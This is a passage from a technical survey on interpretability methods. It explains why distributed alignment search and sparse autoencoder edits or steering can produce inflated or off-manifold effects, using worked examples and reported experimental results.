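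So the groups agree on what patching these sites does and on where name order mainly enters the residual stream. One disagreement that experiments could settle is how often DAS finds a dormant pathway when researchers train it on varied data and require a high IIA. The 4.2% result suggests that a strict threshold would exclude this case, but it doesn't show that it would exclude others.

The rest of the dispute is about what counts as a representation. For Wu and colleagues, a subspace that controls the output under a set of interventions is part of the network's causal structure, even if its effect cancels on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues require the subspace to explain how the network produces its answer without intervention. Both definitions are coherent, but only the second matches the claim that the network uses the representation. By that standard, the MLP direction is a false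 positive, because the MLP as a whole does not pass on the signal that the patching result implies it carries.

Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version. The conference version keeps the term "illusion" and the main IOI measurements. It describes the danger as fabricating a variable instead of finding one that the model uses "in a wide range of contexts". In 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz still described the dormant-pathway interpretation as disputed.

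## Why distributed alignment search favours unnatural directions

The dispute over name order in GPT-2 small concerned a few directions that DAS had found. DAS tends to find such directions because its training objective rewards the predicted output and places no limit on the hidden state that produces it.

### The algorithm step by step

In earlier interchange experiments, researchers looked for a variable in groups of neurons, usually by brute-force search. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with gradient descent and allowed a variable to be spread over many neurons.

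The running example is a network that computes the logical AND of two bits. It rotates the input (x₁, x₂) by 20° to get the hidden units h₁ and h₂, and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The hypothesised algorithm stores each bit in its own variable and then combines the two.

Take (0, 1) as the target input and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first bit from the source should give "true". Copying the hidden unit h₁ doesn't, because each hidden unit mixes both bits, and the resulting sum, 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, is too low. But if we first rotate the hidden state back by 20°, each coordinate holds one bit. Replacing the first coordinate with the source's and undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), with a sum of 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

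DAS learns such a rotation from examples:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables, picks a site, and assigns each variable a number of dimensions.
2. For each target and source prompt, the algorithm runs on the target with one variable set to its source value. The result is the *counterfactual label*.
3. The network runs on both prompts. DAS rotates the two activations, copies the variable's coordinates from source to target, rotates back, and lets the later layers continue.
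4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the counterfactual label more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.

With several variables, each with its own source run, the edited activation is

ĥ = R⁻¹( P₀Rh + P₁Rh₁ + … + P_kRh_k )

Here R is the rotation, h is the target activation, and hⱼ is now the source activation for variable j. Pⱼ keeps the coordinates assigned to that variable, and P₀ keeps those assigned to no variable. With one variable in one dimension, this reduces to the single-direction patch used in the GPT-2 experiments.

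The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(counterfactual label), summed over the training examples. After training, the researcher reports the IIA.

In one experiment, a small feed-forward network took two pairs of objects and judged whether the pairs were both equal or both unequal. Distributed alignment search (DAS) aligned the two variables for whether each pair was equal with the network's first layer, reaching an interchange intervention accuracy of up to 100%, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over neurons and 50% for chance. The DAS figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

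Geiger and colleagues also found that perfect IIA does not guarantee that a variable has been identified correctly. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge entailment between sentences, they found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another. A second rotation then split this subspace almost perfectly into representations of the two words. The network had stored the words, from which their relation could be worked out later.

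They also ran DAS on untrained networks that were right half the time. IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took the experiment as a check that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The rise in wide layers also means that DAS can find random structure that produces the predicted outputs if it has enough to search.

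In this version, the researcher must choose the size of each subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the boundaries between subspaces together with the rotation. Each boundary is a number between zero and the width of the activation. It determines a soft mask, which gives every rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the source run contributes to it. Boundless DAS avoids a separate search over subspace sizes, but it still trains on the cross-entropy of the output.

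### What the loss leaves out

The DAS loss depends on the edited activation only through the output, so two rotations that give the counterfactual label the same probability have the same loss, even if one creates activations that no input would produce. Cross-entropy also keeps falling as the label's probability approaches 1, so an edit can lower the loss by making the network more confident than it would be on the source prompt.

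Both problems can occur in the AND network. Suppose that DAS trains only on examples in which the second bit is 1 in both inputs. For the target (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), copying the first bit raises the score, h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, from −1.20 to 0.08. If we tilt the copied direction by 12.5° towards the direction the output is most sensitive to, the score rises to 0.15, so cross-entropy is lower for the tilted direction. In the coordinates that separate the two bits, the tilted edit produces the state (0.95, 1.21), although the second coordinate is 1 on every training input.

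More varied training data would reveal the tilt. With (1, 0) as the source, the algorithm still predicts "true", but the tilted direction gives a score of −0.15. So training data can partly constrain the direction, but only if they include examples where an unnatural edit gives the wrong answer.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain when this happens in general. Let Δ be the difference between the source and target activations, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation. To first order, moving the activation by v changes the logit difference by w·v.

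If we split Δ into perpendicular parts, their first-order effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of whole-state patching. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' effects add up to a negative number.

In their two-dimensional example, the source differs from the target by Δ = (1, 0), and the gradient is w = (1, 1). The table compares three directions for a target activation at the origin.

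| Direction patched | Effect | Effect of the remainder | Edited activation | Distance from the horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the change, Δ | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Halfway between Δ and w | 1.207 | −0.207 | (0.85, 0.35) | 0.35 |
| Along the gradient, w | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The halfway direction has the largest effect because it moves the activation up by 0.35 in a coordinate that is the same in both runs. The remainder moves it back down by the same amount. No separate mechanism opposes the answer, and the direction does not isolate the variable any better.

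If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this combination of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

With many prompt pairs, Tanyel and Ayvaz average the products of w and Δ into a symmetric matrix M. To first order, the mean effect of patching a unit direction d is then dᵀMd, which ranges from the smallest eigenvalue of M to the largest. Patching the whole state gives the sum of all the eigenvalues. The range depends only on the network and the prompts, so researchers can compute it before training anything.

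If all the pairs share one gradient direction, a single angle determines how far a part can exceed the whole. For an angle θ between that direction and the mean change in activation,

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

Patching along the mean change or along the gradient gives exactly the whole-state effect. Every direction strictly between them gives a larger effect, and the direction halfway between them gives the largest. The ratio of this largest effect to the whole-state effect is 1 when the angle between the mean change and the gradient is 0°, 1.5 at 60° and 3.38 at 80°.

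The direction a method picks from this range depends on what the method rewards. Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective *effect-seeking* if it keeps rewarding a larger effect, as cross-entropy does until it saturates. A *target-aimed* objective is lowest at a stated effect. An example is the squared difference between the edit's effect and the total effect, T. A third kind ignores the edit's effect and uses only the activations, their class labels or the readout gradient. The difference between class means is an example.

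### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first looked at the readout, where whole-state patching gives exactly T, so they did not need to estimate the reference value.

In 1,124 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, at least one direction had an effect significantly above T. The effect of DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of these, and its median effect per model ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 T. When DAS started from the same directions but was trained to minimise the squared error between its effect and T, its effect ended a median of 3.0% away from T. Nothing else about the method changed, so the objective must account for most of the excess.

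The measured angles also matched the theory. On tasks with a single pair of answers, the median angle between the mean change and the gradient was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a ratio of 3.3. When the angle measured on training pairs was used to predict the largest effect on test pairs, the median error was between 2.1% and 5.6% in each of the 13 models that do not cap their logits.

One alternative explanation is that whole-state patching also copies another feature that opposes the answer, which DAS omits. In the agreement tasks of CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues, the two subjects, such as "senators" and "minister", differ in both number and noun. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs to change only the number, cross-entropy DAS had about the same excess and exceeded T in all 84 cases.

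Testing on new examples removes effects specific to the training examples, but not a shift that all examples share. On held-out prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities, DAS exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where at least one direction did. On sentences built differently from the training data, only 97 of 210 cases still had any direction above T, and the median effect of DAS fell to 0.45 T.

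The exceptions are mostly understandable:

- In 27 of the 28 cases where DAS failed to exceed T although some direction did, the target prompt's own answer was "ever", to which the models gave a probability well below 1%. Most of the largest possible effect came from lowering the score of "ever", and cross-entropy gives little reward for lowering an answer that is already improbable.
- On indirect object identification (IOI) with twenty names, no single direction exceeded T in any model. The pairs contrast different names, so their gradients point in different directions. With subspaces of 16 or more dimensions, DAS exceeded T in every case.
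- Gemma-2-9B caps its final logits, and in 47 of its 71 tasks the largest effect was above the predicted maximum. Without the cap, this happened in none.

### What this does to published rankings

CausalGym ranks methods by the strength of their interventions on 29 linguistic tasks. DAS scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. These higher scores look like evidence that DAS locates variables especially well.

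Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the target and source token positions, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 published comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. When they corrected the code and retrained DAS, it still came out ahead on all 19 affected tasks at the five model sizes they tried, so the error doesn't explain its lead. Almost all of the lead comes from exceeding whole-state patching. When they rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models, DAS exceeded whole-state patching at its own best sites by 1.02 to 1.08 times its lead in the ranking.

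CausalGym also reports selectivity, which is a method's score on the real task minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. On the median task, DAS had higher selectivity than whole-state patching only in the two smallest of nine models.

Accuracy benchmarks can hide the excess. IIA records only whether an edit produces the right answer, so an edit that barely succeeds counts the same as one that overshoots. In 317 of the 1,103 readout cases where DAS exceeded T, both DAS and whole-state patching were right on every test pair.

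However, some published scores above the whole-state patching result are unreliable. A one-dimensional DAS direction for sentiment scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b at a site where whole-state patching gives exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the experiment and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

### Effects where the whole state has none

Most sites inside the network are partial cuts, so Tanyel and Ayvaz had to measure the whole-state effect at each one. They mapped 78 tasks in six models with up to a billion parameters. Cross-entropy DAS significantly exceeded whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of prompt could affect, by a median of 0.14 T.

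Patching one site alone might understate its contribution if the network also needs information from elsewhere. The reference for each site was therefore the larger of two values: the effect of patching its whole state alone, and the effect this patch added when one other region of the same layer was also patched. DAS still exceeded this stronger reference at 15,998 sites.

DAS had a significant positive effect at 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had none, even by the stronger measure. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these sites *off-route*. Most of the effects there were small, with a median of 0.04 T and nine in ten below 0.43 T. But a researcher who looks only for significant DAS effects would conclude that the network uses the variable at all these sites.

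Aiming the objective at T doesn't solve this problem, because most single sites naturally produce much less than T. Squared error aimed at T produced an off-route effect at 4,354 sites, slightly more than cross-entropy did. Aiming the same loss at each site's own whole-state effect kept the result close to that effect.

Untrained directions can also exceed the whole-state effect. With effects summed over all sites and the IOI tasks left out, the difference between class means gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect, and the mean gradient gave 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times, as the two-dimensional example would suggest.

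The first-order theory is less accurate inside the network. Its predicted excess had a mean rank correlation of 0.62 with the measured excess. At 4,894 sites, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through changes in attention.

### How a learned direction changes attention

An attention head scores each position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The same geometry applies to these scores. If a is the gradient of the score, patching the whole state changes the score by a·Δ to first order. When a and Δ are perpendicular, this change is zero, but patching only along the direction halfway between them raises the score by half the product of their lengths.

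Such a rise can have a sudden effect because the softmax is exponential. If a position has 1% of a head's attention, raising its score by 4.6 increases its share to about half. Information there that normally hardly influences the final token may then affect the answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how much this matters by repeating each patch with all later attention weights frozen at their values in the unedited target run. Whole-state patching lost 10% of its total effect. DAS lost 39% of its total effect and 58% of its excess over whole-state patching. At the off-route sites, DAS lost 75%.

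In a movie-review example for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the target is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and the source has a negative adjective and verb. At the verb in layer 10, the effect is 0.09 T with whole-state patching and 0.86 T with distributed alignment search (DAS). Freezing attention reduces the DAS effect to 0.09 T as well. No attention follows the readout, so freezing attention changes nothing there, and DAS's excess over whole-state patching comes from geometry alone.

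The attention theory is better at explaining how the excess can arise than where it arises. It predicted which sites' effects depend on attention no better than simple predictors did.

### A larger effect and an unnatural activation are different things

In the two-dimensional example, suppose all natural activations lie on the horizontal axis. Patching along the halfway direction then moves the activation off the manifold and has a larger effect than patching the whole state. Patching along the gradient direction moves it even further off and has exactly the same effect as whole-state patching. The gradient direction and the natural one would therefore score equally well on an objective that targets the whole-state effect. The misleading patch in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network also matched the whole-state effect exactly.

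An edited activation can also be natural, in the sense that some input produces it, and still have a larger effect than the source activation. This happens with the halfway edit if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, because the edit then lands inside the disc, at (0.85, 0.35).

When patching the whole state has a positive effect, patching part of it can have a larger first-order effect only by moving the activation perpendicular to Δ, the difference between the source and target activations. This takes the activation off the straight line between the target and the source. Whether it also leaves the natural region depends on how much natural activations vary in that perpendicular direction. A cross-entropy objective can therefore reward movement in directions that the change of prompt doesn't affect, and it doesn't penalise movement in directions where natural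 activations hardly vary.

The size of an edit can't be used to tell whether it is off-manifold, because patching a subspace never moves the activation further than patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz write that off-route effects have the behavioural signature of what Grant and colleagues call pernicious divergence. This evidence is about outputs, so it doesn't establish that each of the 4,300 edits produced an off-manifold activation.

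### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect beside the whole-state effect at the same site:

1. Measure the whole-state effect with a confidence interval, using the stronger reference that also allows for one other region of the layer.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is significantly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
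3. If the whole-state effect is not significantly above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

In each case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention frozen. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The last row comes from a different prompt, which ends in "I felt very".

| Site | DAS effect (T) | Whole-state effect (T) | Ratio | Share of DAS effect lost when attention is frozen |
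|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 12% |

The check needs at most five patched forward passes per test pair for each site, and it works for directions from any method. Its reference can miss effects that require three or more regions together, or that depend on the earlier tokens of a region. The check measures only the size of an effect, so a direction that passes may still be wrong, like the gradient in the two-dimensional example. The check also doesn't show whether an excess is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues would say, evidence of latent causal structure.

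### When the map need not be a rotation

Using a rotation means assuming that each variable occupies a flat subspace. The formal definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some networks seem to store information in curved forms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the rotation R is replaced with any invertible function.

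They prove that any algorithm can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that produces it.
- The network has enough structure to match the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
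- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that each activation comes from only one input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute any variable of the algorithm from the activation. The third means that after a swap, the inverse map can always return an activation that gives the predicted output. The assumptions don't require the network to produce that activation on any real input.

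Sutter and colleagues consider the second assumption close to true in practice, and prove that transformers with random real-valued weights satisfy it almost surely. The third assumption can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce all their outputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in the proof as extreme overfitting, because it requires complete information about the network. The theorem does not establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

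Their experiments show that training can come close. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and repeated the equality experiment. With rotations, IIA for the equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the information was in the earlier layers. With the reversible network, which is more flexible, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was above 80% even when the network being studied had random weights.

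In the IOI task, the algorithm's only variable recorded which of two orders the names came in. The flexible map reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. It also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task. If a network can't do the task, a match with the algorithm's predictions is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

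Two results suggest that "any algorithm" does not fully hold in practice. First, an algorithm for the equality task that copies the first object stayed at about 50% IIA with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their reversible network. Second, when the training and test prompts in the IOI task had no names in common, the flexible map had a low IIA on the test set, so testing on new names exposed the false alignment. By contrast, testing on new prompts in RAVEL and new sentence templates in IOI did not remove the excess of linear DAS.

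IIA with linear maps followed the largest model's performance much more closely during training. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear representations intuitively more plausible, but they could not formalise this intuition. They also found linear maps whose IIA was higher than the network's own accuracy, so a linear map may also partly learn the task. They advise restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to believe the features are linear, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, small models trained to predict a property from activations, and never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

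*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the problem as one of deciding which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It reports that no pretrained large language model is known to realise a causal variable non-linearly, so the restriction to linear maps is less of a limitation for now. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

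*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can join causally unrelated features to imitate a hypothesised variable. In one of its tasks, a map that combined a rotation with a more general linear transformation made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Pure rotations, which are less expressive, failed to recover meaningful representations in the tasks that needed more expressive maps.

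## Sparse autoencoder edits and amplified directions

Unlike DAS, which learns a new direction for each hypothesis, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of directions in advance. It usually learns them from activations alone, so its training doesn't reward directions for making the network produce a predicted answer. SAE edits can still move activations outside the natural distribution, because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly and because researchers often set its latents to strengths that the network doesn't produce.

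### From an activation to latents and back

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation h into a list of latent strengths f, and the decoder turns those strengths back into an activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form, in slightly different notation:

f = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

SAE(h) = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the fixed direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, sums the results, and adds a constant vector b_dec. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps those above a learned threshold. One of the paper's SAEs, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, has about 16,000 latents, of which about 60 are active on an average token.

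Training minimises the squared distance between h and SAE(h), together with a penalty on active latents if σ doesn't already limit their number. The *reconstruction error* is whatever the SAE fails to rebuild:

e = h − SAE(h)

The simplest way to change the strength of a latent is to encode h, alter that strength and decode the result. But this also replaces h with its reconstruction, SAE(h), which is a separate edit.

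Suppose h = (2, 1, 0.3). An SAE with b_dec = 0 rebuilds it as (1.8, 0.9, 0), using a latent of strength 1.8 along the first axis and another of strength 0.9 along the second. The error is (0.2, 0.1, 0.3). A later layer computes y = h₁ + h₂ + 4h₃, and a researcher switches off the first latent to see how much it contributes to y.

| Activation | Value | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1, 0.3) | 4.2 | – |
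| Reconstruction, no latent changed | (1.8, 0.9, 0) | 2.7 | −1.5 |
| Reconstruction, first latent off | (0, 0.9, 0) | 0.9 | −3.3 |
| First latent off, error added back | (0.2, 1, 0.3) | 2.4 | −1.8 |

Without the error, switching off the latent seems to lower y by 3.3, but 1.5 of this would have happened if the researcher had changed nothing. Adding the error back leaves only the intended change of 1.8. In general, for a latent with direction d,

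ĥ = h + (s_new − s_old)d

where s_old is the strength the encoder found and s_new is the one the researcher wants. If the two are equal, the edit returns the original activation exactly.

Adding the error back doesn't guarantee a natural activation. The error comes from the original activation, and the network may never produce it together with the feature's new strength. The error can also contain some of the feature the researcher wanted to remove. In the example, 0.2 of the first coordinate survives because the SAE underestimated it. Engels and colleagues find that reconstructions by Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 2, are about 10% shorter than the original activations, so a similar remainder is plausible in practice.

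### Whether reconstruction errors are worse than noise

Grant and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions diverge from natural activations, but the distances they measured don't indicate how much this divergence affects later layers. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested that effect in GPT-2 small. He replaced activations either with their reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original, and measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

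On average, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. Reconstructions are shorter than the originals, but this did not fully explain the difference. Nor did errors accumulating over many tokens, since the ratio stayed above 2 at the edited token even when only one activation in the text was replaced. Many reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as a typical random point, while others changed them far more.

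Gurnee took this as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors and lose information the later layers use. Another explanation is that uniform noise disturbs GPT-2 less than more realistic noise does, which made his random points unusually harmless. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison using differences between pairs of random vectors with the mean and covariance of natural activations. They confirmed that reconstructions do more damage than uniform noise, but the effect of the new baseline was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the two had nearly the same effect for SAEs of various sparsities. The agreement varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why. Engels and colleagues later summarised the follow-up work as making the effect disappear, but this result does not support such a strong claim.

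The effect of SAE error is no longer puzzling when compared with the realistic baseline, but the error still isn't harmless. If an SAE misses some of the model's features, its errors will consist partly of those features, so we should expect the errors to disturb the output about as much as a natural difference of the same size. Inserting reconstructions therefore still changes the computation more than uniform noise of the same size would.

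Engels and colleagues fitted a linear function that predicts an SAE's error vector from the original activation. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They call the part it misses *nonlinear error*. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, with sparsity held fixed, larger SAEs had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. This suggests that the features a larger SAE would learn are mostly in the linear part of a smaller SAE's error. Encoding activations with a slower search for the best latent strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

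To see which part of the error harms the model's predictions more, the researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error. Adding back either part restored the predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. So neither part seems to be responsible for most of the damage. If the nonlinear error stays constant as the SAE grows, the error will still need to be added back with larger SAEs.

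### Choosing an SAE by its error or by its output

A reconstruction with a small squared error can still lose information that a particular later component uses. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different linear readouts. For instance, one may be wrong only in the first coordinate and the other only in the second. A component that uses just the first coordinate will then work badly on the first reconstruction and normally on the second.

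*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that for middle-layer SAEs of fixed sparsity, the share of variance explained can rise with scale while the model's behaviour is less well preserved. It attributes this misleading rise to growth in activation variance, and recommends judging SAEs mainly by how well the model predicts text after the reconstruction replaces the original activation. An informal log is weak evidence for a general trend, but the theorem shows why a mismatch between variance explained and preserved behaviour is possible.

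Some researchers train *end-to-end* SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. Lee and Heimersheim note that such an SAE might preserve the output through a different computational path, much as DAS can. One variant therefore also penalises differences in later layers' activations.

Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the error directions of these SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The output changed little up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. The errors were large, but the output was unusually insensitive to their directions over that range. An SAE can therefore preserve the output while passing large errors to later layers.

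### Changing the strength of a latent

Researchers can set a latent's strength to zero, multiply it, or *clamp* it (hold it at a chosen value). Even if they add the autoencoder's reconstruction error back, the edited activation may be unnatural because the new strength can be higher than any the network produces.

In 2025 experiments, Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature values by up to 15. Grant and colleagues cite these experiments and suggest that such edits could diverge significantly from the states a network produces itself, but they do not measure whether these edits did. Whether an edit pushes a feature outside its natural range depends on its starting value as well as the multiplier. If a feature's values naturally run from 0 to 10, multiplying 0.5 by 15 gives 7.5, which is within the range, while multiplying 4 by 15 gives 60. A later unit that computes max(0, 0.5s − 10) from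 the feature's value s outputs 0 throughout the natural range, but outputs 20 when s is 60.

A latent set to an ordinary strength can still be unnatural given the rest of the activation. Suppose one latent is active throughout French text, and others respond to particular French words. If a researcher raises only the first latent on an English sentence, the edited activation may indicate French text without any of the French words that normally accompany it. This is the patch-closure problem with latents in place of coordinates, so checking the latents one at a time would not reveal it.

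Lee and Heimersheim ran a similar test, raising latents that were inactive throughout the surrounding passage. Raising them changed GPT-2's predictions more than moving in uniform random directions did. Whether the effect was larger than that of the covariance-matched baseline depended on the type of SAE and its sparsity, with stronger effects from SAEs that use fewer latents per token. This shows that the later layers respond to the directions, but it doesn't establish that they respond as they would if the text itself had activated the latent.

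The direction of the change also matters. Jack Lindsey reported in 2024 that switching off an active latent affected a model's behaviour much more than doubling its strength. In the edit formula, both changes move the hidden state the same distance in opposite directions, so distance can't explain the difference. Deleting information can do damage without creating an unnatural state.

### Activations built entirely from latents

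If an activation were just a collection of independent latents, any plausible set of them should give a state that the network treats as natural. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* describes a test of this idea at layer 1 of GPT-2 small. The researchers took the active latents of a real activation and swapped each for another, keeping the strengths. They chose the replacements in three ways:

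- at random;
- from latents that are active about equally often;
- so that the strongest latent had a similar frequency to the original one, and the others had the same cosine similarities to it as in the real activation.

They then moved a real activation towards each synthetic one in steps of 0.5 and recorded the step at which the state after the last layer changed fastest. For comparison, they did the same with real activations from other prompts as targets. The last column gives the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these steps for synthetic targets and for real ones. A gap of 0 means the distributions are identical.

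| Target of the movement | Average step of fastest change | Gap from real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Random vector with natural mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Latents matched for geometry as well | 43.5 | 0.11 |

Matching the geometry made the synthetic activations behave much more like real ones, but it also put them closer to the starting point, which by itself makes the change come sooner. With steps scaled to the total distance, the gap was 0.22 for latents matched for geometry and 0.19 for latents chosen at random. The paper's discussion ranks the two in the opposite order, but its table shows no advantage for geometric matching in this version of the test.

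The researchers think reconstruction error explains little of why the synthetic activations lack plateaus. They conclude that real activations are not arbitrary "bags" of latents. They did not model which latents tend to occur together, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from latents appearing without the ones that usually accompany them. The experiment also replaced every active latent at once, which is a much larger disturbance than changing one.

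### Steering as the same operation without a dictionary

Steering a model means adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour:

ĥ = h + mv

The direction v may be a mean difference or learned through training, and m is the steering strength. Editing an SAE latent has the same form. Clamping an inactive latent to m is identical to adding m times its direction. If the latent is already active, clamping adds its direction multiplied by the difference between m and the current activation, while steering adds the same vector regardless of that activation.

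Increasing m eventually makes the output worse. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested how several steering methods affect Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's performance on unrelated tasks. For each behaviour, they chose the strength that steered best, without regard to other abilities. Adding mean-difference vectors to the residual stream reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.2% to 14.0%, and on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 66.3% to 25.0%. These results don't measure how much milder steering would reduce accuracy.

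Clamping an SAE latent is the same kind of edit, but these figures don't directly apply to it because the harm depends on the direction, the strength, the layer and the number of tokens edited.

### The validity-decay model

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this damage to activations leaving a manifold. To separate it from the intended effect, they use pairs of completions for the same prompt, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. *Preference* is the log-odds of the positive completion against the negative one. *Utility* is based on the total probability of the two completions, which they treat as the probability that the model does the task properly.

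Suppose the model gives the positive review a probability of 0.03 and the negative review 0.01, although real probabilities for whole reviews would be lower. The preference is ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10, and the utility is ln(0.04/0.96) = −3.18. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.003 and 0.0001, preference rises to 3.40 but utility falls to −5.77.

The model rests on two assumptions. One is that when the network handles an input reliably, its activations almost always lie on or near some low-dimensional set. The other is that the later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from this set, and that this loss of *validity* causes most of the damage from steering. For positive strengths, Xu and colleagues give average validity the form

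D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold again, L sets how far validity extends around that point, and p sets how quickly it decays. Negative strengths have their own three values. Preference and utility then follow

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β′D′(m) + b′

where α measures how well the steering direction matches the preference direction, and D′ has the same form as D but its own fitted values. The constants β, b, β′ and b′ set the starting levels. Steering thus affects preference both directly and through validity, but affects utility only through validity.

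The table shows what happens when m₊ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, α = 1, and β and b are zero.

| Strength m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity D | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Preference | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

Preference rises with steering up to m = 2, then falls because the loss of validity outweighs the effect of the added steering. With p = ½ instead, preference would level off near 2, which is closer to the typical experimental pattern of a nearly linear rise, a bend and then a flat stretch. Utility typically peaked near m = 0 and declined on both sides.

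### How much the good fit shows

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to results from Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on tests of psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. The curves explained more than 95% of the variance in most settings, for both weight changes and steering vectors. But a preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters, and the data form a fairly smooth curve in one variable, so many other formulas with as many parameters would probably fit too.

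Xu and colleagues also fitted the curves on training examples and applied them unchanged to test examples. For steering vectors, the utility curve predicted the test data well in 17 of 18 cases, with R² between 0.96 and 0.99, but R² was 0.37 in the other. The preference curve was less reliable, with R² from 0.65 to 0.99 apart from one case at −0.14. A negative R² means that the curve predicts worse than always guessing the average. Curves for direct weight changes sometimes failed badly, with R² as low as −12.03.

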